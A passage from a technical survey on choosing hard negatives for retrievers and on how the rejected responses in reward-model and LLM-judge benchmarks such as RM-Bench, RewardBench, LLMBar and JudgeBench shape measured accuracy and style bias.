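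The gradient is largest for the negatives that the model scores highest, and some of those are correct answers that nobody labelled. Annotators marked an average of only 1.1 relevant passages per question in MS MARCO. Qu and colleagues read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and judged about 70% of these passages to be correct or highly relevant. For example, the second-ranked passage for a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz had no label, although it explains that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, and works through a conversion.

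When the researchers used such passages as negatives without checking them, MRR@10 fell from 0.333 to 0.260. They then scored the candidates with a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and passage together, and kept only those with a relevance score below 0.1. For the megahertz question, they kept the 14th-ranked passage, about processor speeds, as one of the negatives. Training on the filtered negatives raised MRR@10 to 0.364.

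ANCE improved on random negatives without any such filter. It drew one negative per positive from the top 200, while Qu and colleagues used four. ANCE may therefore have picked up fewer false negatives, but neither group tested this explanation. Karpukhin and colleagues used a simple filter that rejected any BM25 passage containing the answer. This works for short factual answers but not for questions that need an explanation.

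Another filter needs only similarity scores. Moreira and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and *NV-Embed* (2024) and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) both adopted it. A separate retrieval model scores the positive and all the candidates, and the developers keep only candidates that satisfy

$$\text{sim}(q,p^-) < 0.95 \times \text{sim}(q,p^+)$$

If the positive has a similarity of 0.80, the cut-off is 0.76, so the method keeps a candidate at 0.74 and discards one at 0.78. The method is called positive-aware because the cut-off depends on the positive's score for that question. It assumes that a passage almost as similar to the question as a known answer is probably an answer too. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) also avoided the hardest negatives and trained on what it called semi-hard ones.

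Current systems combine several of these methods. According to Wischounig and colleagues, some developers still start with in-batch negatives, because harder ones would not help the model at that stage. Google moved Gemini Embedding from negatives selected in advance to negatives mined during training, and also used a language model to remove false negatives. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) likewise uses language models to check mined candidates before training. The TriSampler method avoids the hardest candidates and looks for passages about as close to the question as the positive is, but with a different meaning from the positive.

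The survey estimates that mining hard negatives during training takes about three times as much compute as training with random negatives, and that false negatives reduce performance by 10 to 15% in difficult domains. Part of its evidence for this reduction is the difference between ANCE and RocketQA on MS MARCO, but those systems also differ in their language models, batch sizes and training data. The fall from 0.333 to 0.260 within Qu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of harm.

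### Testing against random items

Random negatives can also make a test misleading, as developers of recommender systems have found. They test a recommender by checking how high it ranks an item that a user actually chose. Ranking a whole catalogue is slow, so they often rank the item against a small random sample instead.

Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items. System A always ranks the right item 101st. System B ranks it first for half the users and 2,001st for the other half.

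| How often the right item succeeds | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten in the full catalogue | 0% | 50% |
| Top ten against 100 random items | over 99.9% | 50.1% |
| Ahead of one random item | 99% | 90% |

System B is better for users who see ten recommendations, but both sampled tests favour System A. System A ranks only 1% of the catalogue above the right item, so a random sample of 100 contains about one such item, and the other 99 or so already rank below the right item.

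*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) shows that metrics which rank the right item against a random sample of other items can put two recommenders in the wrong order, even when averaged over many samples. As the sample shrinks, the ranking metrics all reduce to the AUROC, the probability that the right item beats a random one. Preference accuracy against randomly drawn mismatched responses has the same form, and can mislead in the same way if the scorer's real task is to find the best of many good responses.

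### Handcrafted and mined negatives for the same queries

Evaluators can instead write difficult negatives by hand, but these may contain shortcuts. SugarCrepe (Hsieh et al., 2023) tests models that match images with captions. Each item has a photograph, its true caption and a false caption that adds, replaces or swaps an object, attribute or relation. The researchers had found that models could do well on earlier benchmarks of this kind without access to the image, because many of the false captions were implausible or badly written, so they discarded false captions that a text-only model could reject.

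Handcrafted negatives may still differ from the errors a system encounters in use, even after a shortcut has been removed. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) tested whether the two are similar, using six models, SugarCrepe and an older benchmark, SVO-Probes, whose negatives change the subject, verb or object of a scene. For each of 100 images and 100 captions, they collected each model's ten highest-ranked results. Human annotators identified the wrong results for SVO-Probes, and the language model o3 did so for SugarCrepe.

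The researchers then kept the queries and the correct answers fixed and changed only the source of the wrong answers. The table gives the share of wrong captions that scored below the highest-scoring correct caption when the query was an image, averaged over the six models.

| Source of the wrong captions | SVO-Probes | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Handcrafted | 91.6% | 94.8% |
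| Mined by other models only | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| Mined by the tested model | 34.6% | 76.6% |

The bottom row is not a fair test of the models, because a wrong caption is in that group only if the tested model had already ranked it in its top ten. The correct caption has to rank even higher to beat it. This selection largely explains the low accuracy, as it did for the ChatGPT judges on LLMBar. Beňová and colleagues call this condition circular and use it only as a lower reference point.

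Captions mined only by other models have the opposite bias. They exclude everything in the tested model's top ten, so they can rank above the correct caption only when it is also outside the top ten. On SVO-Probes, the correct item was outside the top ten for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and on whether the query was an image or a caption. On those queries, the correct item ranked above 63–74% of the negatives mined by other models and 79–91% of the handcrafted ones. In the photo collection behind SugarCrepe, each image has five correct captions, and the models ranked at least one in the top ten for 78–95% of the images, which helps explain why the mined captions were easier than the handcrafted ones there.

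The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as who labelled the results, so the reversal has no single clear cause. The reversal does mean developers can't assume handcrafted negatives are harder or easier than those a real search produces.

Good performance on handcrafted negatives was also a weak guide to search accuracy. FLAVA and SigLIP2 scored almost the same on SVO-Probes (86.3% and 86.0%), but when the researchers used them to find captions for images, FLAVA's first result was right for 62% of the queries and SigLIP2's for 78%. Success on a query's handcrafted negatives also did not predict whether the first result for that query would be right. However, each model failed the handcrafted test on at most 35 queries, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

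On SVO-Probes, ranking the correct item above ten negatives mined by other models was as difficult as ranking it above 209 to 431 random ones. Mined negatives also needed more checking, because some were correct answers that the benchmark had not labelled. By the benchmark's labels, the first result was right for only 6–21% of queries, but human annotators accepted it for 54–90%, so the labels had made the models look far worse than they were. The mined captions that all three annotators rejected were still 4 to 8 points harder than the handcrafted ones.

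### Changing the positive as well as the negative

A pair's difficulty also depends on the positive. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied both the positive and the negative using data from online deliberations, in which people wrote their opinions and then voted on or rated other statements. The scorer is an embedding model, which turns text into vectors as a dense retriever does. It gets a comparison right if it places a person's own text closer to the statement they liked better than to the other one, so its score is a form of preference accuracy.

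Four widely used embedding models got between 57.8% and 65.2% of the real comparisons right. The researchers then used GPT-4o to write 875 harder comparisons, each pairing a statement that expressed the person's opinion in different words with one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the wording. In one example, the original text says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Sentence-T5-XL rated a near-copy with the opposite message as more similar to the original (0.87) than a faithful paraphrase (0.82).

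On the harder comparisons, the four models scored 48.3%, 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%, a spread of 42 points, whereas on real votes they had been within 8 points of each other. The two lowest scores were far below chance, so those models were mostly relying on wording. This didn't show up on real votes because people who agree often use similar words.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the data used to train sentence-T5-XL. For each of 2,000 synthetic opinions, they generated an easy and a hard positive and an easy and a hard negative. Easy positives agree with the opinion in nearly the same words, and hard positives agree in different words. Easy negatives disagree in different words, and hard negatives disagree in similar words. Each training run used 750 examples.

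| Positive in training | Negative in training | Accuracy on real votes | Accuracy on harder comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Easy | Hard | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Easy | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Easy | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | No training | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Hard negatives produced most of the improvement on the harder comparisons, but the model also needed hard positives to do best on real votes. When both positives and negatives are easy, wording predicts the right answer, and training on them slightly lowered accuracy on real votes. When both are hard, wording predicts the wrong answer, so the model has to rely on something else.

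The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. All the runs used settings the researchers had chosen for examples in which both sides were hard. In a separate experiment, they chose settings for training examples whose wording favoured the right answer. Accuracy on real votes then reached 67.0%, only 1.6 points below the 68.6% of their main model, which they trained on hard examples. The real votes are the fairer test because the harder comparisons came from the same prompt as the hard training examples.

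### What carries over to preference pairs

The gradient argument applies to reward models because they use the same loss with one negative. A reward model that already scores the correct answer about Schrödinger's cat ten points above the cat-food paragraph learns almost nothing from that pair. Blair and colleagues' results also suggest choosing both responses carefully, for example by pairing a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one.

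The case for keeping some easy negatives is weaker for reward models. A retriever searches the whole collection, so it must reject irrelevant passages, and training only on BM25 negatives made it worse at this. A reward model used for best-of-N sampling rarely scores irrelevant responses, so it gains little from learning to reject them.

Positive-aware filtering transfers badly to reward models. Many of the best hard negatives for a reward model are near-copies of the correct answer, and a similarity filter would remove them. In the example about religion and politics, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.82. The cut-off is 95% of that, or 0.78, so the filter would discard the reversed statement, which has a similarity of 0.87. Replacing similarity with reward doesn't solve the problem, because adding a constant to every reward changes which responses fall below 95% of the chosen one's score,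 even though the ranking stays the same.

Hard negatives are also harder to mine for preference evaluation. The developer of a search engine can score every passage in the collection and find the wrong ones that rank highest, but there is no complete list of possible responses to a prompt. Evaluators have to generate responses by sampling from the policy or by searching for text that the reward model overrates, and a better search might always find a harder negative. There is also no full ranking against which to check preference accuracy, as there is for a recommender tested on 100 random items.

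Hard negatives are also difficult to label. Even for the simple scenes in SVO-Probes, pairs of annotators agreed only moderately well about which captions matched, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In retrieval, a question such as how many kilohertz are in a megahertz at least has a factual answer, and a good enough cross-encoder can recognise a passage that gives it. But whether a refusal is better than a sketch of a *Game of Thrones* episode depends partly on what the rater values, so a benchmark builder who uses a model to remove false negatives from such pairs also builds that model's preferences into the labels.

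## Experiments that vary the rejected response and hold the rest fixed

Handcrafted and mined captions differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one cause. A controlled experiment keeps the prompt and the scorer the same and changes one property of the responses, such as their style or how much they differ in quality. RM-Bench is the most detailed such experiment on reward models.

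### Nine comparisons from one prompt

Liu and colleagues began with one right and one wrong answer to each prompt. Both were detailed and used Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. For mathematics and code, the answers were unedited samples from GPT-4o. For chat, they had GPT-4o answer factual questions and then used prompting to insert errors. Annotators dropped a prompt if the right answer contained a mistake or the wrong one didn't.

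There are two kinds of safety prompts. In 157 cases, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong response is an overcautious refusal by GPT-4o. In the other 284, the request is harmful and the right response is a refusal. GPT-4o wouldn't reliably write the harmful answers, so an uncensored Llama model wrote them. In this group, the label could therefore be guessed from which model wrote each response.

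GPT-4o then removed the Markdown from every answer to make a plain detailed version, and summarized that version to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three versions of the right answer with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 for the 1,327 prompts. The table shows the average length of right and wrong answers in tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process.

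| Domain | Prompts | Concise (right / wrong) | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each an average over three of these comparisons. The right answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, the two styles match in the normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the hard ones.

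The matrix below is a made-up example, calculated with the noise model from earlier. The right answer is better by 1 unit, the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds 1 unit for detail and another 0.5 for Markdown.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | 76.0% | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| **Right: detailed** | 92.1% | 76.0% | 63.8% |
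| **Right: Markdown** | 96.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, 76.0%. The three cells below the diagonal give an easy accuracy of 91.3%, and the three above it give a hard accuracy of 50.0%. Without the style bonus, the same scorer would get 76.0% in all nine cells, so the 41-point difference between easy and hard accuracy comes entirely from the 1.5 units of style bonus.

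### Scores on RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, much like the made-up scorer. Of the top 20 models, 13 scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

SOLAR-10.7B showed the opposite pattern. It got 57.5% of the easy comparisons right, 67.6% of the normal ones and 69.4% of the hard ones, so it seems to prefer plainer or shorter answers. The labels "easy" and "hard" are based on a bias that most reward models share, and they don't fit SOLAR. A developer who looked only at hard accuracy would choose SOLAR, which scores 23 points higher than Skywork on that measure, although Skywork is 7 points better when the styles match.

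Scores have risen since then. Skywork averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons, while *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Hard accuracy has also improved. In the results from *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a model from Skywork's second series with only 1.7 billion parameters has a hard accuracy of 54.9% when the four domains are weighted equally, as they are in the original scores.

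### What a score below chance means

Skywork's hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A scorer that couldn't detect errors and had no other preference would get 50%. To score much lower, it would need a preference that favors the wrong answers.

The nine comparisons help separate the two problems. If a scorer that judges only style prefers a detailed wrong answer to a concise right one, it also prefers a detailed right answer to a concise wrong one. Each failure on a hard comparison therefore has a matching success on an easy one, so easy and hard accuracy average 50%, and normal accuracy is also 50%. Anything above 50% on these measures is evidence that the scorer detects errors. Skywork's average over all nine comparisons was 60.6% in mathematics but only 54.5% in code, so it detected some of the mathematical errors and few of the programming ones.

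Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) show the difference more clearly in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a reward model on a public set of preference pairs, starting from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |

Hard accuracy is almost the same in both domains, but for different reasons. In chat, the model can usually identify the response with the factual error when the two styles match, but style sways its choice when they differ. In code, it barely beats chance on matched pairs, and its easy and hard accuracies average 51%. Reducing its bias toward long answers should help a lot in chat, but it won't improve the model's ability to tell correct code from incorrect code.

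The concise answers create a different problem. In chat, the summary of a right answer is about a ninth as long as the plain detailed version, so it must leave out most of the content. Someone who wanted an explanation might reasonably prefer a 489-token answer with one factual error to a correct 40-token summary. A summary of a wrong answer can also omit the error. Some hard pairs may therefore be false negatives, especially in chat. This would fit the audit described earlier, which flagged far more hard chat pairs than normal ones. But the audit inferred bad labels from models' answers, and a shared bias toward long answers could produce the same pattern.

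Normal pairs are not perfectly matched either. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the right ones, so a preference for longer answers still slightly favors the wrong answer. The best hard comparison is probably between a plain detailed right answer and a wrong answer with Markdown, because neither is a summary. However, researchers usually publish only the three averages, which don't show this comparison separately.

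### Varying the size of the quality gap

RM-Bench changes the style of an answer and tries to keep its error. Other experiments change how much worse the rejected response is.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAG-RewardBench*, a test for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They collected answers from 24 language models, averaged the grades that four commercial models gave each answer, and built pairs with different score gaps. Accuracy rose with the gap for both ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models, as the noise model predicts.

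For the final benchmark, Jin and colleagues kept 1,485 pairs with a gap between 1 and 2 points. The best of 45 scorers, a 70-billion-parameter judge, got 78.3% of them right. The same judge would have scored higher if the researchers had chosen a wider gap.

Labels are also more reliable when the gap is wide, so accuracy rises both because the scorer's task is easier and because more labels are correct. The researchers dropped prompts where the graders disagreed, which should reduce the second effect.

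*LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, by Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), builds the quality gap into the text instead of using graded answers. Each of ten artificial tasks has five requirements, and the answers are written in steps, each meeting every requirement the previous one met plus one more. An answer that meets four requirements is better, on the task's own terms, than one that meets three, and nobody has to judge by how much. The researchers compared answers one to five steps apart, showed each pair in both orders, and allowed the judge to declare a tie.

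When the better answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama-3.1-8B picked it in 61% of comparisons, Qwen2.5-32B in 94%, and Qwen2.5-14B in all of them. When it met five more, all three judges picked it every time, so they would have scored the same on a test built from those pairs.

### Pairs of equal quality

The same study included 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Accuracy can't be measured on these pairs because neither answer is better. But any preference a judge shows between them must come from something other than the requirements, and showing each pair in both orders helps identify what.

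A judge that picks the same text in both orders is responding to something in the text, while one that picks the first answer both times, or the second both times, is responding to position. A judge can also pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. The table gives the count of each outcome and repeats the accuracy at a gap of one requirement.

| Judge | Same text twice | Same position twice | Winner in one order only | Tie twice | Accuracy at a gap of one |
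|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 94% |

Qwen2.5-14B is the most accurate judge, but it never declared two equal answers a tie in both orders, and in 27 of 60 pairs it preferred the same text in both orders. Something other than the requirements, perhaps length or wording, affects its verdicts. This influence was too weak to outweigh a difference of one requirement, so it did not affect the judge's accuracy. It could matter on pairs with a smaller gap, or in best-of-N sampling, where a policy may produce several equally good answers and this influence would determine which one the user sees.

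Llama-3.1-8B has a different fault. It followed position in 58 of the 60 pairs. Its 61% accuracy at a gap of one is not much better than the 50% it would get over the two orders by always following position. A tester who saw only the 61% might have blamed poor understanding of the requirements.

The 60 pairs come from only ten tasks, and Usami and colleagues treat this part of their work as exploratory. Two answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in clarity, so a consistent preference for one isn't always a mistake.

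Identical answers remove that doubt, but they also remove the surface differences that a biased judge would respond to. All three judges declared a tie on each of 40 pairs of identical, non-empty texts, including the two judges that almost never declared ties on differently worded answers. The "dark current" of the title, named after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness, is a preference between two identical texts, and a judge without it can still be strongly biased by style.

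A separate experiment with computer programs comes closer to a proper control. For each of 96 small programming problems, the researchers had a correct program, a differently written program that gave the same results, and a faulty one. They confirmed this by running the programs on every permitted input. Three newer judges, told to ignore style and length, declared a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs in both orders. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.8 chose the correct program over the faulty one in 96% of comparisons, and gpt-oss-120b did so every time. The problems were simple variations on eight templates, but the result shows that judges can ignore surface differences and still detect real ones.

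Allowing ties also makes accuracy harder to interpret. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B as a judge on 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, with right and wrong answers of similar length. Switching from a neutral judging prompt to a stricter one cut accuracy from 82% to 59%. Accuracy fell because ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts, while wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. When the judge did pick a winner, it was right 88% of the time with the stricter prompt, up from 83%. A developer who must always choose one response would prefer the neutral prompt, but one who can send ties to a human might prefer the stricter one.

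### Debiasing and the trade between easy and hard pairs

If hard accuracy mostly measures a preference for style, reducing that preference should raise hard accuracy without improving performance on matched pairs. Researchers have tried several ways of reducing it.

The simplest approach is to correct the score for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested two such corrections on FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other subtracts the estimated average reward for responses of the same length, leaving only the part of the reward that length doesn't predict.

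Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They wanted to know, for each of 74,508 training pairs, what would happen to the reward model's loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons if that pair counted for more. Retraining the model 74,508 times was out of the question, so they sampled slightly altered copies of the trained model and calculated

$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\; \ell_j(w) - L(w)\big]$$

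Here $w$ denotes the parameters of one copy, $\phi(w)$ is its loss on, for example, the hard comparisons, $\ell_j(w)$ is its loss on training pair $j$, and $L(w)$ is its average training loss. If the copies that fit pair $j$ unusually well also tend to do well on hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and $\chi_j$ is negative, which predicts that giving the pair more weight will lower the loss on hard comparisons.

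The researchers specified a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower one on normal and hard comparisons, used these predictions to solve for the training weights that should produce this change, and retrained the model. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
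| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| With penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| With full length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| With reweighted training pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

(Shinoda and colleagues' scores for the original FsfairX are about 4 points higher overall than those in the RM-Bench paper, so the table is best read within each model.)

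The full length correction raised FsfairX's hard accuracy by 30 points, while its normal accuracy fell by less than 2. The average of easy and hard accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 69.9%, so the corrected model is no better at finding errors. It now does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, as SOLAR did, because the correction went too far and left it with a preference for short answers. This result is the clearest evidence against ranking reward models by hard accuracy alone. The lighter penalty did bring a real gain of 1.4 points on normal comparisons and 1.7 overall.

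Reweighting had a similar effect on Gemma. In chat, hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, about the same as easy accuracy (65.5%), while normal accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. In code, where the original model could barely detect errors, none of the three accuracies changed by more than a point. The researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench, so these gains do not show how well the method would work on an unseen test. On RewardBench 2, which they consulted only when choosing settings, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

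The method did serious damage only on harmless prompts that deserve an answer, where easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% and normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen response was a full answer and the rejected one a short refusal. Reweighting had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27. When they restored it to 1 and retrained, the fall in easy accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on hard comparisons remained. Length is a shortcut in many preference pairs, but a helpful answer really is longer than a refusal, so a method that treats all length differences as bias will also remove a legitimate signal.

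Setting separate goals for each kind of prompt avoided most of the damage. Accuracy was 82.0% on easy, 71.2% on normal and 52.6% on hard comparisons, and the overall score rose by 1.7 points. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, so part of the improvement may be specific to RM-Bench.

### Editing the reward model directly

BiasReducer changes only the last layer of a reward model. That layer turns the model's internal description of a response, a vector $h$, into a reward by computing $w \cdot h + b$. Liu, Miao and colleagues first used natural pairs and controlled rewrites to find a direction $C$ in this space for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them). They then replaced $w$ with

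$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

If $\lambda = 1$, moving $h$ along $C$ no longer affects the reward. The researchers chose a separate $\lambda$ for each attribute and limited how much the edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. For a new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most affect the rewards, without access to the labels.

They tested five reward models on three sets of pairs in which style tends to favour the wrong response. The first is the hard comparisons from RM-Bench. The second is the part of JudgeBiasBench, a 2026 benchmark, that covers superficial qualities such as length, assertiveness, appeals to authority and emotional tone. The third, Arena-StyleConflict, consists of 1,000 real votes in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much formatting.

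| Test | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, superficial qualities | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |

The RM-Bench averages give more weight to domains with more prompts. When the four domains are weighted equally, as in the original benchmark, the rise is from 46.0% to 56.6%.

These gains are hard to interpret without scores on matched pairs, which the main results don't include. A rule that always chose the shorter response would get 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, because every preferred response is the shorter one. The set also selects votes that go against the usual preference, so it is likely to contain more careless votes than a random sample. JudgeBiasBench covers more kinds of bias and is harder to score well on by reversing a single preference, so the 7-point gain there is more convincing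 than the 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict.

There is some evidence that the edits did more than reverse a bias. The researchers trained two small policies with the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the results. With the edited version, the average length of Qwen3-4B's answers fell from 331 words to 285, and their quality grade rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B also wrote shorter answers, but their quality grade barely changed (4.02 and 4.01).

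### Rewarding the reasons for a verdict

The methods above reduce the influence of features that researchers name in advance. Chen and colleagues instead tried to teach a judge which differences matter in each pair. Their model, RightDiff, lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, for example, while extra length usually isn't. It then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against them and gives a verdict.

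The two training methods being compared start with the same model, which has learned the format from 50,000 worked examples. Outcome-only training rewards the model whenever it picks the right response. The full method multiplies this reward by a score for how well the model's listed differences and criteria match a set of reference reasons, so a right verdict with the wrong reasons earns little.

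| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then outcome-only reward | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then reward for outcome and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Outcome-only training raised the judge's score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, while the share of correct verdicts without matching reasons nearly doubled. A developer who tracked only RewardBench would have seen steady progress. The reference reasons came from another language model, so the last column measures agreement with that model's reasoning rather than with an independent standard. Chen and colleagues report RM-Bench results by domain and not by style pairing, so it is unclear whether the full method made the judge better at finding errors or less biased toward longer responses. Neither limitation affects the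 finding that the two benchmark scores moved in opposite directions, because both benchmarks count only correct verdicts.

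## The same scorers on easier and harder benchmarks, and audits for shortcuts

A judge can improve on RewardBench but not on RM-Bench, or the reverse. Comparing the same scorers across benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much the rejected responses matter, although benchmarks usually differ in other ways too.

### RewardBench's two sets of chat pairs

Lambert and colleagues built 290 of RewardBench's 358 Chat pairs by matching an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, such as Llama 2 Chat 70B and Guanaco 13B. The other 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of graded chatbot answers, and match an answer graded 10 out of 10 with one graded 1, or an answer graded 9 with one graded between 2 and 5.

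Chat Hard has 456 pairs. Only 37 come from MT-Bench, and their grades are closer, with one answer graded 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. The rest come from LLMBar, 100 from its natural set and 319 from its adversarial set.

The 20 best open models in the original 2024 tests averaged 94.7% on Chat and 59.9% on Chat Hard. The table shows five models' scores on each part of Chat Hard.

| Scorer | Chat | MT-Bench, closer grades | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial |
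|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 96.9% | 86.5% | 93.0% | 70.5% |
| Starling-RM 34B | 96.9% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 42.6% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 95.8% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 51.7% |
| Zephyr-Gemma 7B | 95.8% | 83.8% | 74.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 57.3% | 67.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |

Closer grades explain little of Starling's drop, since it still got 34 of the 37 MT-Bench pairs right. Nearly all of the drop came from the adversarial pairs, which make up 70% of Chat Hard. ArmoRM and Starling tie on Chat, but ArmoRM scores 28 points higher on the adversarial pairs, so a developer with only the Chat scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

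Qwen has the opposite problem, matching ArmoRM on the adversarial pairs but scoring close to chance on Chat, where most other models make almost no mistakes. A developer would have badly overrated Qwen by testing it only on adversarial pairs, or SOLAR by testing it only on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

### Natural and adversarial pairs in LLMBar

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar's natural set by sampling pairs from existing preference datasets. They edited or discarded pairs until one response in each remaining pair clearly followed the instruction better.

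They built the adversarial set in four ways. The largest subset, with 134 pairs, uses a stronger writer's answer to a neighbouring instruction, as described earlier. For 92 pairs, GPT-4 changed the instruction and ChatGPT answered the changed version. GPT-4 wrote polished but unhelpful answers for another 47, and the researchers made the last 46 by hand.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 got 93.5% of the natural pairs right, 20 points more than on the adversarial ones. Two older reward models did worse on the adversarial pairs too, falling from 68% to 31% and from 70% to 38%. Two human experts agreed with each other on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, so the adversarial responses aren't closer in quality. Models find these pairs hard because the worse response looks better, and this is the kind of hard pair that the earlier calculation on wrong labels favours.

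The subset built from neighbouring instructions also penalises scorers for preferring a stronger model's writing, a shortcut that works on Chat. The stronger model wrote the chosen response in most Chat pairs, but in this subset a weak model usually did. Starling got only 31.3% of these pairs right, while Qwen got 83.6%. Qwen may have some bias against polished writing, which would also help explain its low Chat score, but nobody tested this.

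With a prompt that listed rules for judging, GPT-4 got 80.8% of adversarial pairs right when it answered directly, but 76.6% when asked to explain its reasoning first. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning was often more biased toward the polished response than the direct verdicts.

### JudgeBench's pairs from a single model

A scorer can't use authorship to identify the correct response if one model wrote both. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly. They expected a model that can't answer a question reliably to have trouble recognising its own correct answers.

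The result was 350 pairs: 154 on college exam subjects, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming. Automatic checks supplied the labels, but some had rejected correct answers because of their formatting, which would have let a judge find the "wrong" answer by its format. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini check the answers too, and dropped any on which the two checks disagreed.

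The best scorers get up to 97% of RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs right. Five reward models near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard scored between 59.4% and 64.3% on JudgeBench. None scored above 54.8% on its 42 programming pairs, though that is too few pairs for a precise figure.

Removing the authorship cue is only one possible reason for this gap. JudgeBench's questions are also harder, and Tan and colleagues suspect that many reward models had been trained on the dataset behind RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Authorship may also matter less than expected. In an experiment by Malik and colleagues, factual questions built for RewardBench 2 were no harder when all four responses came from one model than when they came from several.

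JudgeBench's scoring rule also lowers judge models' scores. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer at least once and never picks the wrong one. A judge that guessed independently each time, without declaring ties, would score 25%, and one that always chose the first response would score 0%. A reward model scores each response separately, so order doesn't affect it and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt is therefore better than guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model both scored 64.3%, but the scoring rule was stricter for Claude.

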